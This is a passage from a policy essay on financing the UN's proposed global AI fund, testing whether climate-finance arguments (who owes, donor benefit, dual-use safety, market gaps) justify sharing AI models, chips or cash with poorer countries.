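- at 0.05%, $2 trillion of transactions

In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That implies a company with revenue of more than $300 billion. At the levy's rates of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of revenue, a company with $300 billion in revenue would pay $30 million to $150 million a year. The fund would need 20 to 100 companies of that size to raise $3 billion in a year, and only a handful of technology companies are that large.

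His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That is about $130 million a year, so a similar charge would take more than seven years to raise $1 billion. Passengers in countries such as France have to pay the charge, whereas a technology company could leave the AI scheme at any time.

The other options would mostly change the form the money takes. Creditor governments could cancel debt if the debtor spends an equivalent sum on AI, and development banks could add loans to the fund's grants. Cryptocurrency exchanges could donate a small share of their transactions, though few industries have less predictable income.

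### Still a proposal in late 2026

Guterres promoted the fund throughout 2026. He announced it again in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, and told a conference in Shanghai later that month that he would soon present recommendations for it, as Global Issues reported. On 23 November, the UN's news service still described the fund as his proposal (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, allAfrica, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund among the initiatives that his successor will have to build on.

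The UN has little experience of raising such sums for digital projects. Its pooled fund for digital cooperation, which started in 2023, had attracted $8.6 million in commitments by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The smallest version of the AI fund would need more than a hundred times that amount.

Some governments have money for AI but prefer to spend it themselves. BABL AI's *UAE Announces $1 Billion ‘AI for Development’ Initiative at G20 Summit* (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. National programmes let donors choose the projects and take the credit, but they add to the fragmentation that Guterres wants to avoid. The UAE's initiative also does nothing for the 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that he said risk being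 left out.

Traditional donors are cutting back. Official aid fell by a record 23% in 2025, according to International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026). *The Global Fund at a Crossroads*, written by Ibrahim for the watchdog Aidspan, argues that even the AIDS fund's latest round of pledges will not sustain its current approach. The GCF will probably hold its next pledging conference in late 2027, when it will ask many of the same governments for four more years of funding.

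## Do the reasons for climate transfers apply to AI?

A fund that nobody has to pay into depends on donors having reasons to give. Climate donors have several, and anyone who uses the climate regime as a precedent assumes that similar reasons hold for AI. The full argument by analogy has four premises:

1. Someone owes the transfer.
2. The giver gains from it too.
3. The thing shared is safe to spread.
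4. Markets will not spread it widely enough on their own.

Either of the first two can be enough, because a state may transfer technology that it owes to others or that it expects to benefit from sharing. The other two are both necessary, because a debt does not make a dangerous technology safe to transfer, and a fund is unnecessary if people everywhere can already get the technology.

### Who owes what for AI

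Climate duties are based on past emissions and ability to pay, as Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch note in *Borrowing the Rulebook*, a study of what a UN tax treaty could learn from the climate regime.

The first reason, responsibility for past emissions, has no close equivalent in AI. Some of the carbon dioxide that British factories emitted in 1950 is still warming Bangladesh, and scientists can estimate how much. No country owes others a comparable debt for developing AI. The main alternative reasons for sharing AI's benefits are exposure to risk, the use of the world's data, and ability to pay.

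Of the reasons for sharing AI, exposure to risk is the most like responsibility for past emissions, because in both cases some people bear a danger that others created. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and mentions risk as a possible further ground, since companies that expose the whole world to danger may owe it compensation. Dennis and colleagues add that AI-enabled attacks could do more harm in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond. But most of this harm has not happened, and nobody knows how to divide the blame. Risk also supports a different kind of transfer. A chemical company owes the village downstream of its plant safeguards and compensation, but not a plant of its own. Similarly, the leaders in AI might have to pay for other countries' cyber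 defences, but not share the models that cause the danger.

The argument from data is that AI companies benefit from resources other people created. Some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. Companies also rely on publicly funded science, schools and power grids. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that companies therefore owe something in return to the people who built up and maintain these shared resources.

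The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people do not have to pay for benefits that merely come their way. On this view, if you enjoy a neighbour's garden as you walk past, you owe nothing for its upkeep. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this does not excuse AI companies, which collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This is a good reply, but it leaves open who should receive the money. A fisher on a remote island, for example, may have written none of the text the companies collect. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so the practical course is to benefit everyone.

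Even if data contributions could be roughly traced, payments in proportion to them would probably go largely to rich countries. Most leading models work best in English, which suggests that English speakers supplied much of the text. The argument better supports an equal share for every person, though it does not establish how large that share should be.

Ability to pay carries over from climate most easily, and two works on AI cite the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in this connection:

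- Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, cite the principle, as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied it, as a major example of international law that takes account of what each country is able to do.
- The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert report from a Beijing-based organisation, uses it as a precedent for assigning AI duties by level of development and technological capacity.

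The second of these relies less on the climate principle than it seems to. The experts want leading developers to take responsibility for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones), and want to relieve poorer countries of heavy compliance burdens. They do not use the principle to show that anyone must pay. Their precedents are the Global Environment Facility, an older environmental fund, for an AI development fund, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property for technology transfer.

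A duty based on ability to pay is also not specific to AI. A rich bank has the same duty as a rich AI company, and either could fulfil it by buying mosquito nets. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology has an unusually large effect on living standards, and that those able to help bear more of the duty when governments fail to act. These arguments give AI companies a reason to contribute, but they do not show that the companies should contribute AI.

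Human rights law supports a more specific claim. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that this can require access to a technology that people need for health, education or other basic rights. They concede that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for those rights, and that the claim to access ends once people's basic needs are met.

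### What the giver gets back

A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in Kenya slows warming in Germany as much as a tonne avoided in Berlin, so Germany gains when it pays for Kenyan solar power. This reasoning covers only part of climate finance. A sea wall in Tuvalu protects nobody in Germany, yet the Green Climate Fund devotes more than half of its support, measured in grant equivalents, to adaptation. Since climate donors already fund a lot of work that brings them little direct benefit, it would be odd to require AI transfers to benefit donors more.

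Some uses of AI have widely shared benefits. A system that detects an outbreak early can protect neighbouring countries, and better cyber defences in one country can stop an attack from spreading to others. Dennis and colleagues compare this with satellite-tracking data, which the United States shares even with China to prevent collisions in orbit.

General AI capacity is different because it can turn a recipient into a competitor. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* quotes a UN comparison between AI and climate change, where costs "do not fall evenly" and poorer countries need assistance. The article also says the analogy is limited because the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves over AI than over emissions. If that is right, they will also be reluctant to give away anything that could weaken their position.

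Leading states can still gain customers and allies by supplying AI to other countries. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. But a government with this motive will favour promising markets and useful allies, which often leaves out the poorest countries.

The proposed solution, a "Grand Bargain", exchanges access for safety commitments. A leading state or group of states would offer models, computing power or a share of the profits. The recipient would adopt common safety standards, let others check its compliance, and keep dangerous models away from countries outside the agreement. All states gain if everyone follows such rules, but each has a reason to leave the effort to others, especially if it fears that the rules will hold back its own industry. The risk of losing access gives a state a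 reason not to cheat. The provider could also do some of the checking, for example by monitoring any cloud computing it supplied for signs that someone is training a risky model.

Dennis and colleagues warn that the provider could abuse this arrangement. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for terms that preserve its lead. The recipient would accept because the deal was better than the restriction, even though the deal left it worse off than it had been before the restriction. To judge whether an offer is fair, one should therefore compare it with what the country would have had if the provider had done nothing.

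Dependence can make even a fair deal coercive, because the provider can threaten to cut off hospitals' access to AI over something unrelated, such as a country's vote at the UN. Yet the safety bargain only works if the provider can withdraw access from a country that breaks the rules. An independent body could decide whether a country had broken them, and a long notice period would give hospitals time to switch providers. These measures would limit abuse but also weaken the penalty.

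Commitments can also put countries at a lasting disadvantage. Harvard International Review reports fears that limits on AI development could stop poorer countries from catching up. Dennis and colleagues see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for security and have come to resent the resulting inequality.

The bargain also offers the least to the countries that most need help. A state that could build a dangerous model can demand a lot in return for not building it, while a low-income state with no prospect of building one has little to offer, except perhaps help in enforcing export controls.

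### Solar panels and dual-use models

An advanced AI model is dual-use, unlike a solar panel, which is of little use as a weapon. The knowledge of biology that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. A donor that gives away a model's weights can't recall the copies if it later regrets the decision.

Governments have responded mainly by controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that governments can keep chips from particular buyers because chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to contain. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, and Japan and the Netherlands help enforce the rules.

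The climate regime has never had to work around controls of this kind. The World Internet Conference argues that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may erode the lead of the countries that impose them. Many of its contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes, which the controls affect directly. The properties that allow chips to be controlled also make them suitable for conditional sharing. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development between countries as one possible use of control over chips.

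Sharing could also make AI development itself more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied competition between AI developers in 2022, and Dennis and colleagues draw on their work to argue that sharing technology can intensify a race. A made-up example shows how. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that taking part costs 10:

- A country with a 5% chance of winning can expect 5, which is less than the cost, so it stays out.
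- If the leader shares technology that raises the chance to 20%, the country can expect 20. It joins the race for a net gain of 10.
- The leader could still keep it out by promising it money worth more than 10, on condition that it does not compete.

Each new competitor adds to the pressure to release AI models before testing them properly. Sharing the technology would intensify this race by adding competitors, while sharing money can ease it, as long as the recipient trusts that the money will come.

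The objection applies mainly to middle powers. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the computing power for a single leading training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. An equal share of the smallest proposed UN fund would give each vulnerable state about $11 million, roughly 1% of that amount and too little to compete in developing leading models.

Misuse is the more serious worry for poor countries, because it requires only access to a capable model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A scheme that promised poorer countries Anthropic's newest models would, for now, promise them access that the company also withholds from the general public in rich countries.

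The usual reply is to share something else. For dual-use technologies, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would share the benefits through tools or services instead of sharing the underlying knowledge. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services. A company can also offer a general model through an API, which lets it keep the weights, refuse dangerous requests and block abusive users.

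This reply answers most of the safety objection, but a country that receives only finished tools remains dependent on whoever makes them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow, specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little computing power. A donor can share a crop-advice system freely, but should examine a protein-design tool much more carefully.

### What markets leave out

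A transfer scheme may be redundant if companies are already spreading AI around the world, and the case for this has grown stronger. In January 2025, ChatGPT was officially available in all but seven UN member states, and the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones. In July 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accepted that some consumer AI is widely used around the world because of markets. They also count ordinary sales as a legitimate way to share benefits, as long as the price does not unduly limit who can use the product.

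Affordability is probably the part of the opposing case that has aged worst, because prices were already falling quickly when Dennis and colleagues compared them with incomes. Other gaps close more slowly:

- **Connectivity.** Two billion people still lack internet access, according to figures from 2025 that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study of the region found that 47% of city dwellers had access, against 12% of people in rural areas.
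- **Computing power.** African countries have less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income, the World Internet Conference puts the cost of AI chips there at 10 to 30 times the level in developed countries.
- **Skills.** Only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reported to be working there in 2022.
- **Language.** Lower prices do not cure the poor performance in underrepresented languages that the UN's scientific panel found.

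Most of these are gaps in what people need to use AI, and a cheaper model doesn't help a village without a signal. Private investors tend to neglect these needs, as they do sea walls. The premise therefore holds better for cables, training and local-language data than for the models themselves.

Markets also spread access to AI more readily than they spread its profits. A country that depends on call centres for income could have access to the best chatbots and still lose that income as chatbots replace its workers. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, warn that automation could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. Cheaper AI would make that problem worse, so anyone who expects automation on this scale has a reason to share money even if access becomes universal.

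### One country, three requests

Suppose a low-income country with unreliable electricity asks a leading AI state for help. It would accept access to a frontier model, a shipment of advanced chips, or cash. The premises point in different directions:

| Premise | Frontier model access | Chips | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone owes it | Weak: using the world's data may create a debt, but not one payable in this product | Weak, for the same reason | Strongest: fits both ability to pay and a return on shared data |
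| The giver gains | Yes, through new customers, influence and safety commitments | Some, through sales and influence | Little, unless the cash buys a commitment |
| It is safe to spread | Mostly, through a monitored API; no, as downloadable weights | Yes for a small cluster, if the chips stay where they are | Yes |
| Markets will not supply it | Weak for people who are online | Strong, but chips also need power and engineers | Strong |

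Only API access makes sense for the first request. Handing over the weights would fail the safety test, and the country would struggle to run the model. Chips would give it more independence, but they could go unused without steady electricity.

Cash lets the country choose what to buy. At the prices used earlier, $11 million would buy about 370 advanced chips, or a year of moderate API use for about 51,000 people. The country could also put the money towards mobile masts, which might increase AI use more than either. But the donor would have to trust the government to spend the money well, and Dennis and colleagues note that payments through governments raise concerns about transparency and political interference. Tying payments to services that people use would reduce these risks.

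The country would therefore do best to ask for cash. A self-interested donor is more likely to offer access to its companies' models, which people with an internet connection can mostly buy already.
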